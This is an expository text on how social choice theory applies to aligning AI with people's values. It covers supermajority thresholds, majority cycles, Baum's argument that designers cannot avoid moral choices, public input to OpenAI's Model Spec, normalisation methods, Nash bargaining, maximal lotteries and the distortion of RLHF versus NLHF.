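A group that insists on an answer to every question may find no acceptable thresholds. Dietrich and List imagine a government that has to decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. No set of thresholds guarantees consistent answers to all three questions. If the third question is only whether the weapons would require action, exactly one set of thresholds works. The government then needs unanimity to conclude that the country has the weapons, but one member's vote is enough to conclude that the government should act. Dietrich and List call this "a questionable aggregation rule".

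Designers can avoid contradictions at any threshold by asking the questions one at a time and letting earlier answers bind later ones. The order then affects the outcome. If the three people in the table vote by majority on p and then on q, they accept both, which commits them to the combination. If they vote on the combination first, they reject it, and if they then accept p, they have to reject q. According to Dietrich and List, with a uniform threshold, a different order can turn a yes into a no unless the threshold is above n − n/z. Otherwise, whoever sets the order can steer the result, and people may gain by voting dishonestly.

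### Supermajorities and majority cycles

Majority cycles are contradictions of the same kind, since "B is better than A", "C is better than B" and "A is better than C" cannot all be true. In the cycle among 24 people described earlier, no majority had more than 14 votes. If one goal needed 15 votes to replace another, the cycle would disappear, because no goal could replace any other. The AI would keep whichever goal it had first.

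A threshold of fifteen votes would not guarantee an unbeaten goal for every set of rankings. If eight people rank the goals ABC, eight rank them BCA and eight rank them CAB, each goal loses to another by 16 votes to 8. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proves that with T options, an unbeaten option is certain to exist only if a challenger needs more than (T − 1)/T of the votes. For three options, the threshold must be more than two-thirds, or at least 17 votes out of 24, and for ten options it must be more than 90 per cent.

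Goals can also vary by degrees, such as how candid or cautious a chatbot is. For policies that vary along m dimensions, Greenberg found that the threshold must exceed m/(m + 1), which is one half for one dimension, two-thirds for two and three-quarters for three. His proof assumes that the range of policies has limits and includes every mixture of any two policies in it. It also assumes that people's preferences do not jump when a policy changes slightly, and that people who like two policies at least as much as a third also like any mixture of the two at least as much as the third.

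Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain the worst case. In two dimensions, it has three voters whose ideal policies are the corners of a triangle, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own corner. Moving any policy inside the triangle straight towards one side pleases the two voters at the ends of that side. Two-thirds of the voters can therefore always agree on a change, so the policy never settles.

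The threshold can be much lower if people's ideals do not cluster at the corners. Suppose a large population's ideals are spread evenly across the triangle. The average of these ideals is the triangle's centre of gravity, and any straight line through that point has at most five-ninths of the area on either side. At most about 56 per cent of voters can therefore prefer any given alternative to the average policy.

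*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64 per cent threshold eliminates all cycles, in any number of dimensions, if the population's attitudes are similar enough. This condition restricts both individual preferences and their distribution. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows, under weaker conditions, that no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite policy under a 64 per cent rule. Roughly, voters' ideals must thin out from one central concentration. The guarantee therefore may not apply where people divide into separate camps, although such a division does not make a cycle certain.

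The number of dimensions also matters less if people's opinions on many issues are correlated. Crès and Ünver cite research on the US Congress in which two dimensions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in votes in every Congress but one. They also add to Greenberg's worst case the assumption that a few randomly chosen ideological dimensions connect the issues. Under that assumption, as the number of issues grows, the average voter's policy almost always becomes unbeatable, even under simple majority rule. The threshold needed to prevent cycles among an AI's possible goals therefore depends on how people's values are related, which designers can investigate with surveys.

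### The default wins when nothing passes

Raising a threshold makes an AI more likely to keep its existing behaviour, because fewer proposed principles pass. Suppose that 55 per cent of people want a chatbot to refuse to write students' essays, 45 per cent want it to help, and a principle needs 60 per cent support to pass. Neither a principle of refusing nor a principle of helping would pass, so the chatbot would go on refusing or helping, depending on which it already tended to do.

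In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) trace this to an asymmetry in the usual supermajority rules, which require a special majority for a proposal to win but not for the default. A symmetrical rule would require the same majority for every option, including the default, and leave the matter open if none reached it. They show that a choice between two options cannot combine three properties that people might want.

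| Rule | Minorities can veto | Treats both options alike | Ties only when votes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supermajority with a default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetrical supermajority | Yes | Yes | No |

Some questions can reasonably be left open. Goodin and List, for instance, suggest letting the members of a federation decide them separately. But a chatbot has to respond to a request somehow, even if only by refusing, so in practice an undecided question leads to some default behaviour. Rae made a similar point about politics in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He argued that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because when people disagree about whether to keep a policy, both keeping it and changing it go against somebody's wishes.

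A bias towards the default can be reasonable if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Criminal courts demand strong agreement before they convict because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. CEV likewise requires less agreement to stop an AI from acting than to let it act. But this reasoning holds only if the default is relatively safe, and doing nothing can be unsafe when people need help.

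High thresholds protect only people who can live with the default, although they are often described as a protection for minorities. In the table of five principles, 90 per cent of group 2 and 58.5 per cent of the whole population want P5. A pooled threshold of 60 per cent blocks it, so the rule frustrates the smaller group and protects the opponents in the larger one. The default may also change without a vote, because if developers train a new model on different data, it may behave differently wherever no principle applies. People who blocked a proposal in order to keep the old behaviour may then lose it anyway.

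### How strong a claim must be to count

Thresholds can apply to the strength of a reason as well as to the number of people who support it. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes a content moderation AI deciding whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. In one version, removing the picture scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4. If every option with a positive score is permissible, the AI may do either. With a threshold of 3.5, it would have to leave the picture up.

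Moral philosophers discuss a related question about whom to help. Most people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others from liver spots, but would accept that saving enough people from losing both legs could outweigh saving one life. Adding up benefits conflicts with the first judgment, since enough liver spots would eventually outweigh a death, while always helping the person with the strongest claim conflicts with the second. Philosophers use the term "limited aggregation" for views that try to keep both judgments.

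One way to set a threshold, which philosophers call a relevance view, is to count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as that competing claim, and that claims to avoid death, severe impairment and mild impairment have strengths of 100, 11 and 2. An AI has to choose between saving one person from death and saving ten people from severe impairment. All the claims count, so it should help the ten people, whose claims total 110 against 100.

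Now ten people facing mild impairment join each group. The ten in group A compete with claims of strength 11, so they count and raise the group's total to 120. The ten in group B compete with a claim of strength 100, so they do not count, and the total stays at 110. The AI should now help group A, although both groups have gained the same claims. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin devised this case as an objection to relevance views.

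Relevance views can also produce cycles. With the same numbers, a hundred mild impairments (200) outweigh ten severe ones (110), and ten severe ones outweigh one death (100). But one death outweighs a hundred mild impairments, because mild claims do not count against a death. Some defenders of relevance views accept these cycles and argue that judgments about what we ought to do need not form a consistent ranking.

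The Threshold Approach avoids both problems by drawing a fixed line. Claims above the line always count against one another, and claims below it never count against claims above it. If death and severe impairment are above the line and mild impairment is below it, the mild claims make no difference to either group in Tomlin's case, and the AI helps group B both times. The cycle also disappears, because a hundred mild impairments no longer outweigh ten severe ones.

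The line needs a justification, and defenders of the approach have suggested one based on S. Matthew Liao's theory of fundamental conditions. These are the things people need to pursue the basic activities of a human life, such as close relationships, knowledge and play. They include food and the ability to think and move about. A claim to avoid losing a leg is therefore above the line, while a claim to avoid a hangover is below it.

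An AI that followed this approach would save one person's limb rather than give a million dollars each to a million people who already had all the fundamental conditions. The approach's defenders accept this surprising result because they are asking what we are obliged to do, not which outcome is best. In the version they prefer, we also have no obligation to satisfy claims below the threshold, so an AI could choose to spare five people from liver spots instead of ten. This would leave a chatbot with little guidance, since most of its conversations concern small benefits.

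Critics object that tiny differences in harm have enormous effects when they cross the threshold. Suppose a one-inch cut is just above the threshold and a 0.9-inch cut is just below it. An AI should then prevent one person from getting a one-inch cut rather than a million people from getting 0.9-inch cuts. The philosopher David Lefkowitz argues that any placement of such a threshold on a continuous scale of harms would be arbitrary.

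Defenders reply that claims that seem close may differ in kind. If the longer cut is above the line, it must threaten something important, such as the use of a muscle, while the shorter one is merely unpleasant. They add that a blurred boundary can still separate two real categories, as the one between orange and red does. The line could be a zone, for example from half an inch to an inch and a half, where it is indeterminate whether a cut counts. Relevance views have a similar difficulty, since they also need a point at which a weaker claim becomes strong enough to matter.

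This reply works better as a defence of the theory than as advice to someone designing an AI. It explains why a line might exist, but the designer has to choose where to draw it and decide what the system should do with cases inside the blurred zone. A gradual scale would not remove the problem. Suppose the designer gives weaker claims gradually less weight and then adds them up. If the weight never reaches zero, enough people with liver spots will outweigh a death. If it does reach zero, one claim just above that point will outweigh any number just below it.

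## The view that designers cannot avoid making these moral choices

In every example so far, somebody had to pick a weight or a threshold, and people's answers did not determine which one was right. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that no procedure can spare designers this choice. In a paper published online in 2017 and in print in 2020, he criticises the hope that designers could avoid it by having an AI take its ethics from society.

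He considers two reasons for that hope. One is fairness. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The other is convenience, since developers who would rather not think about ethics can leave it to everyone else. Baum thinks that the first reason survives only in a weak form and that the second fails. His argument has four steps:

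1. Society has no single aggregate view. It has many, depending on the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation.
2. Each of these decisions has several defensible settings.
3. Different settings can make an AI behave very differently.
4. Designers must fix the settings before the process starts, because it cannot run without them.

An AI built to follow society's values therefore follows one of many versions of them, and its designers chose that version whether or not they meant to. The example of the 24 people who ranked three goals illustrates the first and third steps for aggregation. Social choice theorists have traditionally concentrated on aggregation, but many of Baum's examples come from the other two stages.

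### Discount rates, future people, animals and copies

Baum uses discount rates to show how much measurements of people's values can vary. A discount rate is how much less a person values a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates of people's discount rates, based on surveys or behaviour, ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. A benefit that would be worth 100 today but arrives in ten years is worth about 186 at −6 per cent, about 61 at 5 per cent, and nothing at an infinite rate. A self-driving car that used the infinite rate would give no weight to the future harm from its emissions and drive fast, while one that used the negative rate would save energy. Baum also cites a study in which a self-driving car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13 per cent per mile, which would add up to a large amount of fuel across the world's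 cars.

The full range of measured discount rates overstates the designer's problem. Some of the variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, though Baum attributes much of it to the studies' methods. But even modest differences matter over long periods. A benefit of 100 in a century is worth about 37 today at a rate of 1 per cent and less than 1 at 5 per cent. A discount rate resembles a weight, but it is part of what each person values, so designers would find it by measurement.

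Designers must decide whether children, future people and animals have standing, which means choosing whether to give their values zero weight or some weight. Excluding children, who make up about a quarter of humanity, could change the result on some subjects. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Baum thinks parents' concern for their children limits the harm from excluding them.

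Future people have less protection. Earth could remain habitable for a few billion years, so they might vastly outnumber people alive today. If they have no standing, they count only as far as living people care about them, which brings back the uncertainty about discount rates. If they have standing and equal weight, they could outweigh the living. With 8 billion people alive and 80 billion to come, the present generation would have about 9 per cent of the total weight. Nobody can survey people who do not exist yet, so the designer would also have to appoint proxies to answer for them.

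Baum imagines robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farms, or worsen it if farm managers care less about the animals than the workers the robots replace. If the robots also learn from the animals, they may find ways to treat the animals better. They might also produce less meat or, in the extreme case, conclude that the animals should go free. The designer would still need a way to infer a cow's values from its behaviour or a brain scan.

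AIs that can be copied raise questions of both standing and weight. Suppose 1,000 people and one AI have a vote each. If someone makes 1,499 copies of the AI, the 1,500 AIs have 60 per cent of the votes. The designer could make all the copies share one vote, but would then have to decide whether copies that have learned different things are still one voter. Baum sees a dilemma between disenfranchising the AIs and letting them outvote everyone else. He compares the first option to apartheid, under which a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

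Some people refuse to trade certain values for anything, which makes it hard to aggregate values even among living adults. Suppose one person believes that heavy pollution should be forbidden whatever the consequences, and another believes the same about restrictions on driving. An AI that measured the strength of these views might find both infinite. It could combine them only if its designer capped their strength, which would misrepresent what both people think.

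### Why designers have to go first

Designers cannot avoid these decisions by letting the process settle them, because the result can depend on who is included at the start. Suppose 100 adults and 40 teenagers disagree about whether teenagers should have a say in an AI's goals. All the teenagers and 45 adults are in favour, and 55 adults are against. If only adults vote, they exclude the teenagers by 55 to 45. If everyone votes, they include the teenagers by 85 to 55. Each result confirms the electorate that produced it, so neither can show that its electorate was the right one. Baum gives the historical example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Formal work on voting rules that would choose themselves does not solve this problem, because it takes the list of voters as given.

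A more intelligent AI could calculate the result of every possible setting, but it would still need a standard for choosing among them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that, for OpenAI's models, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively, but does not determine how to trade one value against another. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

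Baum sees no guarantee that everyone's values will agree, so designers may need to aggregate them. He also doubts that idealised reflection would reliably improve those values.

Designers also face choices beyond the initial settings. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines an AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive. A faction could then change the AI's goals by killing its opponents. Designers can guard against this only if they decide which changes in a population, or in its opinions, should affect the AI. Forbidding all influence would be too strict, because it would rule out education, which Baum considers a good way to change people's values. The standard for separating good influence from bad helps determine what society's aggregate values are, so designers cannot derive it from those values without circular reasoning.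 Baum notes that another researcher, Prasad, uses the term "democratic imposition problem" for the general difficulty that even a democratic procedure needs somebody to impose some values at the start.

### Moral judgments that disappear from view

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik extended the argument in 2025. They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations that bear on a decision, such as harm and freedom, from social aggregation, which combines the judgments of different people. They argue that developers turn to social aggregation because nobody agrees on how to do moral aggregation, but that this only moves the moral judgment elsewhere, where it may be harder to see.

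Their example of the wartime photograph shows how designers can make a moral judgment visible. The designers of a content moderation AI could list three considerations: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. The first favours removing the picture, and the other two favour leaving it up. If an action needs at least two considerations in its favour, the AI may only leave the picture up. If any consideration against an action rules it out, the AI may do neither. Both rules are open to dispute, but critics can read them and object.

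Now suppose the designers ask 1,000 people what to do with many such pictures and train a model on the majority's answers. The respondents, rather than the designers, now weigh the child's dignity against the record of a war. The designers still affect the result by choosing whom to ask and how to combine the answers. A critic cannot see any of this in the numbers that make up the trained model. If the model leaves the photograph up, the critic cannot easily tell whether the respondents valued history or simply recognised a famous picture.

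Some methods hide more than others. Anthropic published some of the statements that failed to enter its public constitution, so outsiders can argue about whether they should have passed. A reward model trained on majority verdicts gives outsiders much less to dispute. Baum and Slavkovik ask for systems whose assumptions are explicit, open to challenge and possible to revise, but they do not conclude that developers should give up on social aggregation.

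### Principled guidance and fair procedure

Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide developers when human feedback conflicts. The theory offers tests that a rule should pass. One test, independence of clones, requires that adding near-copies of an option not change which of the other options wins. The Borda rule failed this test in the earlier example, where extra paraphrases of answer C changed the winner from B to A. Another test, strategy-proofness, requires that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

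These tests give designers reasons for their choice, so it need not be arbitrary. Baum and Slavkovik accept that the two tests are fairly uncontroversial. They have more doubts about a third, anonymity, which requires that the result never depend on who gave which answer. They think a person's experience or role sometimes justifies a special say, as when a doctor should be able to override a medical AI. The tests also cannot all be met at once. Seth Baum points out that under common conditions no voting rule removes the incentive to vote tactically. Designers therefore have to decide which tests matter most, and the tests do not settle whether a cow or a future person should count. Because a choice made for good reasons is still a moral choice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

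Developers could also share more of these choices with the public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* identifies many stages of development where people could make decisions collectively, including choosing training data, training objectives and measures of success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests periodically asking affected people for their preferences again, since laws and attitudes change. It also describes experiments by Koster and colleagues, who trained AI agents to propose rules for a group and then let people vote on the outcomes. Such votes can take many decisions away from developers. Someone still has to organise the first vote and invite the voters, but that person need not work for the developer.

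Another reply concerns legitimacy. Gabriel argues that people who disagree about morality can still accept principles they reach through a fair process. On this view, a fair process can have more than one possible result. Two countries could count identical ballots under different electoral systems and end up with different governments, and citizens could reasonably accept both governments as legitimate. An official who looked at the ballots and then chose the system that favoured a friend would undermine that legitimacy. Designers who fix and publish their weights before collecting any answers cannot favour a particular outcome so easily, although the outcome still depends on the weights.

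This is a good answer to the charge that any result depending on the weights is arbitrary. It does not answer Baum's claim that designers make moral choices, because somebody must still decide what makes a process fair. It also offers little to those without standing. A losing voter can accept defeat because the vote was fair, but nobody can ask a calf or a person born in 2300 to do the same.

Some choices can still be better than others, even if designers cannot avoid choosing. Baum thinks that giving one vote to each Twitter user who taught Tay might have produced a better result than letting the most persistent ones dominate. Hardly anyone would defend a designer who gave all the weight to one relative. Baum's argument shows that designers have to justify the settings, but it leaves open whether any justification can succeed.

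### Public input and a company's veto

OpenAI's 2025 survey shows how much a developer can still decide when it consults the public. The company picked the prompts in advance, and each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 of them and explained their rankings. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally.

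One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed general persuasive content that did not manipulate people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics. Under the new text, this permission covers any political topic, politician, party or campaign, as long as the content is aimed at a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the chatbot to produce more tailored political content, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first proposal because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting and postponed the second until it had done more research and product work, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

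OpenAI had a reasonable argument for reviewing the results. Participants judged answers one at a time, and someone ranking a single political message cannot see what would happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them. But the review gave the company a veto, with the existing Spec as the default. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override. The company did not check its final proposals with the participants to confirm that it had understood their views.

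OpenAI has kept authority over its Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company said it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct the model.

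Only part of this supports Baum's argument. Somebody had to choose the prompts and recruit the participants, but OpenAI did not have to keep a veto. It could have promised in advance to adopt every proposal that reached a certain level of support, perhaps with an exception for safety.

### Whether aggregation is better than a developer's own values

Baum concludes that his argument weakens the case for aggregation and strengthens the case for giving an AI values that its designers set in advance. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Baum acknowledges that a designer who writes an AI's values directly also has to decide whether future people, animals and copied AIs matter. His argument therefore removes aggregation's supposed advantage of neutrality, but designers who set the values themselves are not neutral either. He also concedes that aggregation may reduce how far designers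 impose their own views.

The earlier example of five principles shows roughly how large that reduction can be. A designer who writes the list alone can choose any of 32 combinations of principles. The five thresholds in the example produced only five different lists, and all of them included P1, which 88.5 per cent of people approve of. A designer who disliked P1 could not remove it by switching between those thresholds, but she could by surveying only the 11.5 per cent who do not approve of it. Aggregation therefore restrains designers only if something also restrains their choice of procedure, such as a law or a public commitment made before they see the answers.

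In practice, when developers have not aggregated people's values, they have often relied on the preferences of company staff rather than a carefully defended moral theory. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that developers are well aware of this. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that how it found outside researchers to examine GPT-4 probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the major companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

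According to the same survey, the model trained on Anthropic's public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. This is some evidence that public input can improve a model, but only for people who already accept the bias test as a measure of improvement. The participants did not choose that test. Baum makes the same point about any claim that crowds choose better values than individuals. Judging which values are better requires a standard, and using the crowd's own opinion as that standard would be circular.

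His argument is strongest where those affected cannot speak for themselves. If most of the weight goes to future people or animals, the designers choose the proxies and interpret the evidence, so the result may differ little from what they would have written themselves. The argument is much weaker for a question such as how blunt a chatbot should be with its adult users, because those users can answer for themselves. A designer who has committed to counting them equally may have to accept an answer she dislikes.

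## The view that principled rules can fix the numbers

Defenders of principled rules argue that the choice of procedure need not be arbitrary, even if somebody has to make it, because only one rule may satisfy a few conditions that almost everyone accepts. The mathematician Kenneth May proved such a result in 1952 for votes between two options. He required a rule to treat all voters alike, to treat both options alike, and to let a single vote break a tie. Only simple majority rule meets these conditions. Anyone who wants a different threshold has to say which condition they reject. Supporters of a supermajority, for example, reject equal treatment of the options by favouring the default.

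The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences, orders any two options only by how people rank those two, and lets no single person dictate the group ranking. Designers who want principles to fix the numbers therefore have to drop one of Arrow's conditions or use more information than rankings contain.

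### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi used more information. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered how people choose between lotteries, such as an even chance of two different policies. If a person's choices meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory, there are numbers u for the policies such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. Harsanyi assumed that the group's ranking of lotteries meets the same conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group must rank policies by a weighted sum:

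group score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group must also prefer a policy that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight is positive.

This is a strong conclusion from mild assumptions, and it excludes the product and the minimum. Suppose that policy X gives two groups benefits of 10 and 0, and policy Z gives them 0 and 10. The smaller benefit is 0 under both. A coin flip between X and Z gives each group 5 on average, so a designer who maximises the smaller average benefit prefers the coin flip to either policy. This violates Harsanyi's conditions, under which a lottery between two equally bad policies cannot be better than both. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a lottery is sometimes better, because it gives each side a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, and then the sum no longer follows.

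The theorem does not determine the weights. Treating people alike seems to require equal weights, but a person's choices between lotteries do not fix the unit of that person's numbers. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weight, as in the earlier choice between X, Y and Z, so equal weights are meaningful only once everyone's numbers share a common unit. Harsanyi thought that people could compare benefits by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. Amartya Sen also questioned whether numbers that predict which risks a person will take measure how well off that person is.

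*The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies this reasoning to RLHF. It argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' benefits, and it makes the population's average benefit the target for the reward model. It acknowledges in a footnote that its numbers concern definite outcomes, while those in the utilitarian theorem concern lotteries. Annotators' choices show how reliably they pick one answer over another, but not what gambles they would accept, so a developer who adds up numbers for definite outcomes needs a separate argument for doing so.

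### Two ways to put everyone on the same scale

If nobody can find a natural unit, designers can construct one. The usual method rescales each person's numbers so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this method from a list of axioms in 1999 and called it relative utilitarianism. Another method divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from that person's average, so that everyone's numbers have the same variance. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend it in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020) as the better way to give everyone an equal say.

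Both methods sound fair, but they can choose different policies. Suppose two groups of equal size have these benefits from four policies:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.38** |
| L | 1 | 10 | **1.10** | 2.24 |
| M | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both groups' benefits run from 0 to 10, so the first method divides everything by 10 and selects L. The standard deviation is about 4.2 for group 1 and 5 for group 2, so the second method, which equalises variances, gives group 1 more influence per unit of benefit and selects K. Equalising variances favours people who care mainly about one policy over those who consider half the policies good and half bad.

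Both methods also depend on which policies are on the list. If the designers delete N, which benefits nobody, the standard deviations become about 4.5 and 4.7, and the second method switches from K to L. Deleting N doesn't affect the first method, but adding a policy O that gives group 1 nothing and group 2 a loss of 10 does. Group 2's range rises from 10 to 20, so each unit of its benefit counts half as much. K then scores 1.5 and L scores 1.1, so the first method switches from L to K. Group 2 has less influence over the choice between K and L because the list now includes a policy that would harm it, even though neither group wants that policy.

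The scaling also creates a jump between having no preference and having a slight one. Alamdari and colleagues leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, because such a person has no range to stretch, but they give anyone with even the faintest preference the full range from 0 to 1.

Alamdari and colleagues mainly use a different approach, which does not add up benefits. They score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Designers can then apply voting rules to these shares, or protect minorities with a principle called the proportional veto core. Under that principle, a policy is unacceptable if, for example, 60 per cent of people prefer the same 40 per cent of possible policies to it. This removes the units, but someone still has to choose how to measure a share of an infinite set. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy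 by how often the AI would take each action in each situation, and measure shares as volumes in the space of these frequencies. A designer who divided the situations more finely could get different shares.

### The Nash product and its baseline

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) comes closest to leaving nothing to choose. Two people can agree on any of a range of outcomes, and each of them gets a known benefit, d₁ or d₂, if they fail to agree. Nash imposed four conditions. No other outcome may be better for both people. If their positions are identical, they must do equally well. Changing the unit or the zero point of either person's numbers must not change the outcome. And removing outcomes that they would not have chosen anyway must not change it either. Only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to maximise the product of the two gains:

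(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The formula contains no weights, and changing the units does not change the result. But it needs a baseline, which is what each group would get without an agreement. Suppose two groups divide 100 hours of an AI's time, and each values every hour equally. If both would otherwise get nothing, the product of their gains is highest at 50 hours each. If group 1 already has 40 hours from an existing system, the product is highest, at (70 − 40) × (30 − 0) = 900, when group 1 gets 70 hours and group 2 gets 30. In this example, each group receives its baseline plus half of the remaining 60 hours. The result carries forward any earlier inequality, which is reasonable in a deal between two firms but harder to defend when the inequality was unjust.

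People's behaviour does not reveal the baseline. Alamdari and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all of a person's rewards leaves their preferred policies unchanged but can change which policy has the highest product. Designers can solve this by naming an outcome, such as the present service or no AI at all, and measuring everyone's gains from there. That replaces an arbitrary number with a choice between situations that people can discuss. The choice is still a moral one, and for a new technology it may not be obvious what would happen without an agreement.

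The product also requires better data than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. Developers therefore cannot always tell from such data which answer has the higher product. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's preferences depend on an answer's features.

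### Randomising over a majority cycle

Some designers prefer to use majority votes instead of strengths of preference, but then they have to deal with majority cycles. A *maximal lottery*, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s, handles these cycles by choosing an option at random. It can be defined by a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the options and draw one option from it. The player whose option more people prefer collects the margin of votes from the other player. A maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever lottery the opponent chooses.

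In the earlier example of 24 people and three goals, B beats A by 4 votes, C beats B by 2, and A beats C by 2. The maximal lottery gives A and B a quarter of the probability each and C the remaining half. Against A, the lottery wins by 4 votes a quarter of the time, when it draws B, and loses by 2 half the time, when it draws C, so its average margin is zero. The same is true against B and C. People's rankings alone determine these probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give second places.

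Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a chatbot in the same way. The two players are versions of the chatbot, and a version wins when people prefer its answers. Developers train the chatbot towards a strategy that no other version can beat, instead of compressing people's comparisons into a score for each answer.

A maximal lottery randomises only when there is a cycle. If one answer beats every other by a majority, however narrow, the lottery always picks that answer. With two answers and a split of 51 to 49, the minority's answer is never chosen. The method therefore resolves cycles but otherwise follows simple majority rule.

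### How much benefit comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give another reason to choose NLHF. They measure a training method by its *distortion*, which is the highest average benefit any chatbot could have given people divided by the average benefit the trained one gives, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of what was possible. They assume that each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in benefit multiplied by a number β. At β = 5, a person picks an answer better by 0.1 about 62 per cent of the time, and one better by 1 about 99 per cent of the time.

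Some loss is unavoidable because the second gap is ten times as large but doesn't produce ten times the advantage in votes. Suppose β is 5 and a chatbot has 100 possible answers. The first gives 20 per cent of users a benefit of 1 and other users nothing. Each of the other 99 gives that same 20 per cent nothing and everyone else 0.1. The first answer has an average benefit of 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others, yet every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. If each annotator supplies one comparison, the data look like coin flips and no method can find the best answer except by luck.

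Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10, and NLHF achieves it exactly. The proof starts from the fact that the trained chatbot wins at least half of its comparisons against any other chatbot, including the best possible one. At β = 5, the amount by which its win rate against the best chatbot exceeds one half is at most 1.25 times its own average benefit minus 0.493 times the best chatbot's. This amount is not negative, so the best chatbot's average benefit is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the trained chatbot's. The guarantee also holds when the developers require the chatbot to stay close to its starting model.

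Standard RLHF does worse. Without that requirement, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is roughly twice the best possible figure, and it never exceeds the square of that figure. With the requirement, it can grow exponentially. For example, suppose β is 10 and developers compare answers a and b almost only with a third answer, c. One person in 5,000 gets a benefit of 1 from b and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few people strongly prefer it, so it gets the higher score. If the starting model hardly ever gives c and the trained model has to stay close to it, training chooses between a and b and picks b. The average benefit is then 0.0002, about 500 times less than the roughly 0.1 that a would have given.

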